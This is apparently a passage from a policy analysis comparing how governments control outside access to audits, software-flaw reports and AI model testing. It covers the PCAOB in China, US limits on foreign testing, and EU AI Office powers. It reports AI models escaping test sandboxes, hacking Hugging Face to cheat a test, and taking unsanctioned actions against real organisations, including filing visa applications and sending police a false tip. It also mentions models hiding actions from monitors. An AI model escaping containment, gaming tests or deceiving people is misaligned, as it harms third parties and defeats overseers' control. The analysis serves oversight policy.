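To make the test hard, the PCAOB selected the kinds of audit that China had previously refused to show, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. It began with five audits and added two after learning more about work the firms had done for other auditors. On the first day it picked another because of something one firm had just disclosed. This was a useful check because nobody could have prepared that file weeks in advance.

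On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was obstructing it, which removed the threat of a ban. It called the results of its inspections "unacceptable" when it published the reports the following year. It had found serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it inspected at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the company's accounts may still have been accurate.

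Seven of the eight audits had such a deficiency, a very bad result even for a bad year. In *Chair Williams Statement on Rise in Audit Deficiency Rates*, Erica Williams, who then chaired the PCAOB, said she expected about 40% of all the audits it inspected in 2022 to have one. If the eight had been a random sample from audits with a 40% failure rate, the chance of seven or more failures would have been under 1%. But inspectors had looked for risky audits, and all eight came from two firms. The PCAOB also said the findings were typical of first inspections elsewhere. The figures are therefore poor evidence that Chinese auditors are worse than other auditors inspected for the first time.

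The inspection findings are better evidence about the effects of secrecy. China had justified its restrictions on national security grounds, but they had also kept inspectors from finding ordinary bad work at audit firms. KPMG Huazhen accepted the findings and said it had taken steps to address them, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB uncovers problems in first China and Hong Kong inspections*. The firm could presumably have taken those steps years earlier if inspectors had been able to check its work.

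The next round of inspections was larger, with about a dozen companies on the list, including Didi, NetEase and Tencent Music, according to unnamed sources in Accounting Today's *PCAOB renews inspections in China as tensions mount*. The two firms inspected in 2022 had a 40% share of the market among US-listed companies with mainland or Hong Kong auditors, and the PCAOB expected to reach 99% by the end of 2023.

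### Five state companies leave New York

On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five state-owned companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They were PetroChina, Sinopec, China Life Insurance, Aluminum Corporation of China and a Sinopec subsidiary, Sinopec Shanghai Petrochemical.

The Trusted Professional's *Five Chinese State-Owned Businesses Plan to Delist from U.S. Exchanges* attributes the decision to the companies' unwillingness to accept audit inspections. Shen and Murdoch (2022) reported in *Several Chinese state-owned companies to delist from NYSE* that none of the companies' statements directly mentioned the audit dispute. Four companies instead said that few of their shares traded in the United States, and PetroChina complained of the paperwork. The CSRC said that listing and delisting were normal, according to The Washington Times (2022).

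The commercial reasons for delisting are credible. PetroChina's American shares made up 0.45% of its share capital, according to Argus Media. The company had never raised further money on the New York exchange after listing and considered Hong Kong and Shanghai strong alternatives, according to the South China Morning Post's *China Life Insurance, PetroChina and Sinopec to delist from NYSE*.

These reasons explain why the companies had little to lose by leaving, but not why all five decided to leave on the same day. Their shared ultimate owner was about to settle with the PCAOB. PetroChina and Sinopec planned to file their applications on 29 August, which turned out to be three days after the agreement was signed. The timing suggests that the inspections played a part in the decision.

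The most likely explanation is that the Chinese government decided which companies' files it least wanted foreigners to read, and took those companies off the exchange before opening the rest. No public document proves this, but it would fit the Congressional Research Service's observation in September that the PCAOB's first batch included no state company managed by the central government. The PCAOB later said that it had inspected audits of large state-owned companies, but that term also covers companies owned by local governments.

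If this is right, the departures probably made the agreement easier to reach but also limited what it achieved. A condition on market access does not constrain a company that can do without the market. Among AI developers, it would not affect a state laboratory that sells nothing abroad or a company that works mainly for its own country's armed forces.

### Access in 2026

Inspections continue. In January the PCAOB (2026) published a report on KPMG's Hong Kong firm. In October its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, met the CSRC's chairman and a vice-minister of finance, and watched an inspection in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that this was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB since the agreement took effect. The Shanghai location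 is significant because China had said in 2022 that the inspectors would have to work from Hong Kong, which critics saw as a way to keep them at a distance.

American politicians are less satisfied than the PCAOB has been. In a July 2025 letter released by the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025), the chairmen of two congressional committees complained that the agreement lets the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information. They also said that Chinese law treats facts about a company's military ties, state ownership and party influence as national secrets. Two months earlier, the Utah State Treasurer's *Letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins from 23 State Officials* (2025) questioned whether inspections were enough when China was cracking down on firms that investigate Chinese companies for investors.

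The first complaint conflicts with the PCAOB's report that nobody withheld anything in 2022, and the letter cites no inspection in which someone did. The other two are harder to answer because they concern facts that may never reach an auditor's file.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins told senators in February 2026 that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether the board had "robust access by competent auditors operating under our rules" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). The members would also look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). The PCAOB has not reinstated its finding of obstruction.

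The ban may weaken as mainland companies turn to auditors based outside China. In the fourth year of inspections, about 70 mainland companies listed their shares in the United States, and most of them had auditors based outside China. The act applies only to companies whose auditors the PCAOB cannot inspect. If Beijing blocked inspections again, a company with an auditor in a third country would apparently be safe from the ban, so it would have less reason to object. The board member who gave these figures in the PCAOB speech, speaking only as an individual, expected close scrutiny of this group. PCAOB inspectors can read such an auditor's file wherever the firm is based, but they may find that the auditor saw very little of the business in China.

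### Software flaws: who hears first

Anyone who knows about an unfixed software flaw can use it to break into systems that run the software. The software's maintainers therefore need to hear about the flaw early, and everyone else should ideally hear once a fix exists.

Chinese rules make the government one of the first to learn of software flaws. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within days, whether or not it has a fix. The rules also restrict sharing information about undisclosed flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese researcher may warn a foreign software company about a flaw in its own product, but not a foreign security agency or a foreign hospital that depends on the product.

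The best-known case concerns Log4j, a free component that a vast number of Java programs use to keep logs. Someone at Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of China's Alibaba, found that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to Log4j's maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation, a US non-profit. The Chinese industry ministry then suspended a cybersecurity information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

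The ministry punished Alibaba Cloud for not telling it about the flaw, not for telling foreigners, but other companies could easily conclude that it is safest to tell the ministry first and wait before telling the software's maintainers. A delay of a few hours would do little harm, but a longer one would leave the maintainers unaware of the flaw while more officials learned of it.

China has a legitimate reason to want early reports of software flaws, because they let the government start protecting its own networks. Log4j, for example, ran on Chinese servers too. This justifies reporting flaws to the ministry as well as to the maintainers, but it does much less to justify restrictions on warning other defenders abroad, especially once criminals have begun to use the flaw. Foreign critics also worry that Chinese intelligence services could exploit flaws before they are fixed. An outsider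 would find this very hard to prove or rule out, since a break-in seldom reveals how the intruder learned of the flaw.

### Article 36 and an AI developer's records

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body unless the Chinese authorities approve. The authorities can handle foreign requests for data under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity.

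Suppose the agent in the invented incident belonged to a Chinese developer and the hospital supplier was in an EU country. The EU's AI Office wants the log, which is on a server in Hangzhou. The developer might want to send it to clear its name, but if the AI Office counts as a law enforcement body, the developer first needs the Chinese government's permission. Without permission, it will be in trouble in Europe if it withholds the log and in China if it sends it. The government will then have shielded the developer without reading or editing the log.

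Article 36 would not apply to an international agency that only collected incident reports if the agency did not count as a court or an enforcement body, which it might not, but other data rules still could. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Data Security Law limits transfers even between an audit firm's mainland and Hong Kong offices. An agency that wanted Chinese members would benefit from settling the rules for transfers in its founding treaty, which could name the office that approves them and give it a deadline.

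These rules don't prevent a Chinese developer from publishing a general report on its safety tests, because Article 36 governs what a company gives to foreign authorities rather than what it tells the public. But a published report is the company's own summary. An agency investigating why an agent escaped would need the log, just as the PCAOB needed the auditor's working papers as well as the signed opinion.

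Official channels do not supply the missing information either. On the new US-Chinese line for AI incidents, the Chinese side decides which version of a developer's report leaves the country.

Foreign bodies without legal powers can expect even less. In July 2026 a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou but failed to get meetings with some leading technology companies. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026) notes that the commission had called for tighter export controls on technology the year before. Companies could reasonably refuse to help such a visitor, so the episode reveals little about how they would treat a neutral agency.

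### Sovereignty, secrets and reciprocity

China objects on grounds of sovereignty to a foreign authority exercising its powers on Chinese soil. The audit agreement answered this objection reasonably well by having Chinese officials hand over the papers and sit in on the interviews. The American reply is that companies choose to list in New York and accept the exchange's conditions when they do. That argument applies only to companies that chose a foreign market, so it does not cover a flaw in free software or an AI developer with no foreign customers.

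The argument from state secrets is stronger in principle, since an oil or telecoms company's files may well contain them. But the government alone decides what is secret, and nobody outside can review the decision. Managed access solves most of this problem. In 2022, Chinese officials redacted nothing from audits they had previously called too sensitive to show, which suggests that the earlier restrictions were much broader than was needed to protect secrets.

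China also asks for reciprocity, which China Justice Observer's *China and U.S. Sign Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement* (2022) lists as a principle of the audit agreement. This was largely a formality for the United States, because Chinese regulators gain much from inspecting American auditors only if American companies raise money in China. The demand would be more serious in AI because both countries have leading developers. Beijing could fairly ask why it should open its companies' logs while Washington limits foreign testing of American models.

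### Why pressure worked on one rule and not the other

The United States had something Chinese companies wanted and could take it away on a fixed date. No foreign government has comparable leverage over China's rules on software flaws. Log4j is not a Chinese product, so a country could not punish China for a late warning by banning it. Banning Chinese software in general would be a very large penalty for a delay that the government imposing the ban might not be able to prove.

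Beijing also gave up less by sharing audit papers than it would by sharing software flaws. Most of the audit information was about companies' past finances, and five of the most sensitive companies were already delisting. Knowledge of an unfixed flaw is immediately useful to a security service, for defence and possibly for attack, and it loses most of its value when others learn of it. A government would probably want much more than stock market access in exchange for sharing it.

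For AI, the most important difference between the two cases is probably that a refusal to show audit papers is obvious. The PCAOB asked for named files and knew whether it had received them. Software maintainers who hear nothing cannot tell whether China is withholding a report or nobody has found a flaw. If an AI agent escaped and its developer caught it in time, outsiders would be equally unable to tell. A country that wants to use its market as leverage should therefore make access depend on regular inspections of developers' logs, not only on a promise to report incidents, because it would know if a government turned its inspectors away.

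## The United States: government control over foreign testing of American AI models

The US government has also sought to control when foreigners may test American companies' AI. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. It reportedly dropped the request about two weeks later. In June, officials had reportedly told the US government's own testing centre to stop publishing its model reviews.

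Testing is the closest thing to an inspection in AI. Testers get access to a model, often before the public does, and try to make it break into a practice network or help design a weapon. Testing by a foreign institute is one of the few existing ways to learn about an American AI company without relying on the American government's account.

### A testing centre that also resists foreign rules

The American centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

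The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists CAISI's tasks, most of which concern testing. The centre was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess "adversary" models and look for hidden back doors in them.

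The last task on CAISI's list was a diplomatic one, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI was also to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. US trade pressure on the EU over its technology rules has a similar purpose.

These tasks can conflict. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model can hide its actions from the software that monitors it. A foreign regulator would want that finding as evidence for a stricter rule, but CAISI has instructions to oppose such a rule if it considers the rule burdensome. A cautious official could leave the finding unpublished without falsifying anything. However, the word "unnecessary" in those instructions leaves CAISI free to accept foreign rules that it thinks are sensible, and there is no public evidence that it has changed a result to suit a company.

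The centre has since changed its name, and its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists both kinds of task. An international agency would probably have to deal with the centre, because the page describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government, and the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, already collects chemical companies' declarations for the OPCW.

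The new centre kept testing AI, though many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026 it announced wider agreements with developers. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). One director lasted only days in April, and the next lasted a few months.

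The centre also never had a firm duty to publish. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Ten days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review of the most capable new models in three steps:

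1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government.

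Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a licence requirement.

The order does not mention foreign testers, but it affects them by letting the US government see a model before any other partner does and by moving an important part of the testing into a classified process. An American official can share an unclassified CAISI result with a foreign agency fairly easily, but somebody has to approve the disclosure of a classified result first.

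The government finished the framework for these reviews in August but had not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As a result, outsiders cannot compare what officials ask of a company with what the framework allows.

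On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report, which relied on unnamed sources. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did, so rivalry between agencies may partly explain the decision.

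Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's reports had shown businesses the security flaws in Chinese models. He did not argue that foreign governments should know about flaws in American models. His letter shows that a politician who cares mainly about national advantage can want more publication if it concerns another country's models.

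The third event came on Friday 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two closely related models it had released three days earlier. Fable was the public version, with extra safeguards, and Mythos went only to trusted partners. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company responded by switching both models off for all customers, including Americans.

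The immediate cause seems to have been a warning from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that he told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that talks about restoring access took place over the following weekend. The European Commission objected that such controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Domestic critics, including the Brennan Center in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), called the ban chaotic.

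The June order's ban on all foreign nationals also covered foreign testers. It was not shielding in the ordinary sense, because it restricted a product rather than a report, and it hurt the company. Anthropic also learned from it that the government could shut down its best model on a Friday evening, which probably made later requests harder to refuse.

By July the government was reportedly also deciding which organisations got early access to new models from both companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called the arrangement voluntary, but that CNBC's sources disagreed.

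### What CAISI went on publishing

The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad. NIST's own list of the centre's news shows at least three assessments released after the reported halt, all of Chinese models:

- **GLM-5.2**, from the company Z.ai. The report is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) posted it on 17 July.
- **Kimi K3**, from Moonshot AI. CAISI and Britain's institute tested it together and published the results on 23 July.
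- **GLM-5.3**, also from Z.ai, which came out on 14 August.

The centre has also continued to issue general guidance, including key practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The list on its site shows no new evaluation of an American model. The list is incomplete, so an evaluation could exist elsewhere on the site, but Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

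Even before June, however, CAISI had not been publishing a steady series on American models. The evaluations that NIST lists from CAISI's first year are also of Chinese models: several from DeepSeek in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026. The joint American and British pre-release test on the list dates from before the centre changed its name in 2025. The halt therefore seems to have made an existing imbalance harder to correct.

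American models do appear in the newer reports, as yardsticks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) names older ones and compares GLM-5.2's general abilities with those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. The Kimi K3 report is less open about the newest. In its text, CAISI (2026) treats them as a group, "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without naming any of them:

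| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser for which the model achieved full control of the target (out of 41) | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in an attack on a simulated company network (out of 32) | 17 | 28.5 |

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The public versions have them on.

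A foreign official can learn from this report that the best American models are very good at hacking, but not which company makes the most dangerous one or how well its safeguards work. Like the phrase "domestic operator" in the invented incident's file, the American average is true, but nobody can follow it up. There is a good reason to leave out the names, because criminals could use them to identify the model most worth breaking into. The omission also spares American companies an official ranking.

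There are also decent reasons to treat Chinese models differently. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards, and no company can step in to prevent harm. A public warning may be the only protection. When an American model runs on its developer's servers, CAISI can report a flaw privately and the developer can fix it. That is a good reason to delay publishing a report until the fix is ready, but not to withhold it permanently.

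### The dispute over British testing

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety. Leading developers let it test models before release, though no law required them to. By the summer of 2026, the institute had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

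The UK institute's tests can reveal information that a company's home government might prefer to keep quiet. On 4 August the institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had gone out of control during its cyber tests and taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. It changed its procedures as a result, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The episode embarrassed the testers at least as much as the companies. Even so, a foreign body had publicly reported a failure of American models two months after CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing its reviews.

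In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. It announced that the model was available only to some American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to others at home and abroad.

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had made a wider request, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official said that asking for the first review was justified "because they're American companies" and that this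 had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The request affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the request the institute's second setback that month.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had quickly reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately confirmed the report to Reuters, whose article ran in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Better confirmation came from the institute, which later tested a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release and described the results in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

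This case is milder than South Korea's. The British institute is a national body, not an international agency. No treaty gave it a right to access the models, and a company could have refused it access for its own reasons. The request delayed testing but didn't change anyone's report, and news of its reversal came only 17 days after the first news of the request.

This still counts as shielding by delay, because the institute sought the information and the government used its position to hold it back. A protected way to share it already existed, since the institute had tested unreleased models in confidence for years. A seventeen-day delay may be trivial for an annual declaration, but it can cover the whole period in which a pre-release test is useful. After release, the institute could use the public version with the safeguards on. That would show what the safeguards let through, which matters,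 but it would reveal much less about what the model could do without them.

### Security review or national advantage?

The security argument for an American review is stronger than it may sound. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find the same flaws for everyone who has it. If the US government gets the model first, it can run it on its own networks and repair what it finds before anybody else can look. Each additional tester also creates another place from which the model, or a list of flaws, could leak. Some of the record fits this explanation well, and some fits it badly:

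| Event | As a security review | As protection of national advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce order of 12 June | Fits: it followed a warning about safeguards | Fits badly: it cost an American company its newest products |
| Pause in CAISI's public reports | Fits as a temporary step, less well as months pass | Fits: buyers and regulators hear less about American flaws |
| Continued reports on Chinese models | Fits partly: anyone can download those models | Fits well |
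| Mythos 5.1 kept from Britain | Fits: access was narrow at home too | Fits |
| Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models kept from Britain | Fits only until their launch | Fits |
| Reversal in October | Fits if the reviews had ended | Fits badly |

The security explanation is weakest for the models launched on 22 September, because once customers could use them, keeping them from an allied government's testers could no longer protect American networks. Even before the launch, nothing obvious prevented both governments from testing at the same time. Waiting makes sense only if British access was itself a danger, yet CAISI had shared a test with the same institute in July. The institute's August accident might have worried American officials, but none of the reports connects it with the request.

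The official's remark about American companies can be read as an admission of favouritism or as a statement about jurisdiction, since governments routinely claim the right to be the first to examine dangerous technology made on their own territory. But the official cited the developer's nationality, not the model's danger, as the reason, and described a policy for every new frontier model. The executive order is narrower and reserves the 30-day review for models that cross a threshold of cyber ability.

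The national advantage behind these decisions is plausibly a head start. The first government to have a strong model has time to repair its own systems and, if its intelligence agencies are interested, to study other people's. Foreign critics suspect China of seeking the same advantage with its rule that companies report software flaws to a ministry. Protecting sales probably did not drive the American decisions, since the June order damaged Anthropic's business and a British test that found nothing alarming might have helped both companies sell abroad.

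The US government seems to have held the review for security reasons and to have made Britain wait for it because it wanted to be first. A foreign tester could not have established this at the time, because the framework was secret and the request had no published end date. A fixed limit on such delays would be more useful to an international agency than an inquiry into the home state's motives. The executive order's 30-day period could serve as a model if it also bound the government, in addition to describing what a company may offer.

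Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the renamed centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could tone down findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. It is too soon for either to have happened, but the change gives foreign readers more reason to ask who edited the centre's next report on an American model.

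### The October reporting requirement

On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, announced that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the statement.

Anthropic had just reported several incidents to the government. One of its models had submitted 20 applications for American visas through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials processed none of them, and the model had not broken into any of the department's systems. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

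The statement demands that companies "immediately disclose incidents", repair the damage, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and prevent a recurrence. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it adds. But it does not define an incident, give a deadline in hours or days, or set a penalty. It is not a law or a regulation, although it refers to a memorandum of understanding that the leading American developers had signed. The task force formally adopted its charter the following week, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Curi and colleagues list Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, among its co-chairs.

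The statement names no foreign government, foreign testing institute or international body as a recipient of reports, and it does not require the task force to pass on what it receives. Officials could use the new line to Beijing to report an incident that affected China, but they would decide whether to do so and what to include.

Foreigners could still get information directly from the developer or from its public disclosures, without depending on the US government. The task force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". If it applies that standard to every company, the developer should tell the hospital supplier in the invented incident directly, even though the supplier is in another country. The neighbouring country's government would have to learn of the break-in from the supplier or from the developer's public disclosures.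 The supplier's patients are in a weaker position, because the statement asks for help for "affected entities and any harmed Americans".

The duty to tell the public is the more valuable of the two for an international agency, because a government can withhold a report sent only to its own officials but cannot easily withdraw one that a company has already posted online. However, the company decides what the post includes. Anthropic published its account late on 9 October and confirmed several incidents, including the one in Philadelphia, but gave no details about the other government agencies involved. It also left out the number of visa applications, which a State Department official made public.

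## Direct reporting by AI developers to the European Union and the OECD

The European Union can question an AI developer about an incident without going through the developer's home government, and can fine it for a misleading answer. The OECD also receives safety reports directly from companies, though reporting is voluntary. Direct reporting prevents ministries from editing a company's account before the outside body receives it. But a home government can still interfere in other ways, and the outside body has to work without that government's help.

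### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers any developer whose models reach users in the EU. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies use to build products. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

The Act's strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which is presumed for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Those that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, much sooner than California usually requires.

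The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to correct a problem. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". The AI Office can therefore punish a developer for hiding facts about a model without proving that the model was dangerous. South Korea, by contrast, faced almost no consequences for years of denials to the IAEA.

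A Scientific Panel of independent experts can also alert the AI Office about a model by a simple majority vote of its members. The Commission can then request information and evaluate the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could report facts that neither the company nor its home government wants to share.

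The staff is small for such wide powers. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission has also hired outside specialists, including METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models (The Irish Times, 2026). This is a sensible way to get expertise quickly, but it makes the EU partly dependent on testers who are themselves subject to American law.

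### Questions about the summer's break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Stan, the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then attacked Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

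The European Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

The AI Office seems to have sent at least two rounds of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August. The requests went to developers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers in the EU, found the AI Office "very cooperative" before it had enforcement powers.

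On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the Scientific Panel that the AI Office had sent its first requests to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", without naming any company. The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

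The later questions were about the break-ins themselves, and the Scientific Panel helped to write them after its meeting with Virkkunen. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what OpenAI and Anthropic had to tell the AI Office:

- every instance in which a model had breached containment;
- whether the EU was affected;
- what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and its safety and security practices.

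These questions suggest what the volunteered documents lacked. A company that chooses what to hand over will write about the incident already in the news. A question about "every instance" also covers those unknown outside the company, such as the attempt eleven days earlier in the invented incident. If the company omits that attempt and a whistleblower later reveals it, the AI Office has grounds for a fine even if the attempt itself broke no rule.

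Bot Mutiny reports that the panel's experts told Virkkunen of inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices at leading developers, which raised concerns that many incidents might go unreported.

### Does the law cover a test?

Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Many lawyers are less sure, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' break-ins happened during tests.

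Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in had affected customers in the EU.

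The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but it doesn't establish that the Act contains one. The exemption ends when a developer puts a model on the market, and an escape doesn't meet that condition. The exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real-world conditions", but this doesn't seem to help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to leave the laboratory.

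The Commission may have a better argument. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be easiest to defend for a model already on sale in the EU, because its developer has a continuing duty to assess its risks. Stan identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. If Europeans could already use Sol when it escaped, OpenAI would have to argue that a released model becomes exempt again each time the company tests it.

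Both companies answered the Commission despite the legal doubt, perhaps partly because refusing would have looked worse than anything in the logs. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

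An international agency should not count on such cooperation. Its treaty would need to cover testing explicitly, because a developer is most likely to discover a new kind of failure while testing an unreleased model.

### How a home government can still interfere

A home government can keep the model itself away from the EU. The AI Office's powers depend on a developer's presence in the European market, so they are of little use against a model offered only at home. The Next Web reports that the EU spent months asking for Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026 to provide it. The AI Office had no power to compel access then. The Commerce Department's export order that month, on two newer Anthropic models, also covered European testers. A request like the one that delayed British testing could also postpone a European evaluation.

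Governments can also interfere through secrecy law. If the US government classified part of OpenAI's log, American law would forbid the company to disclose what European law required it to report. A Chinese developer could face a similar conflict under China's Data Security Law. The AI Office would at least know whom to ask about the missing entries, but a fine would punish the company for its government's decision.

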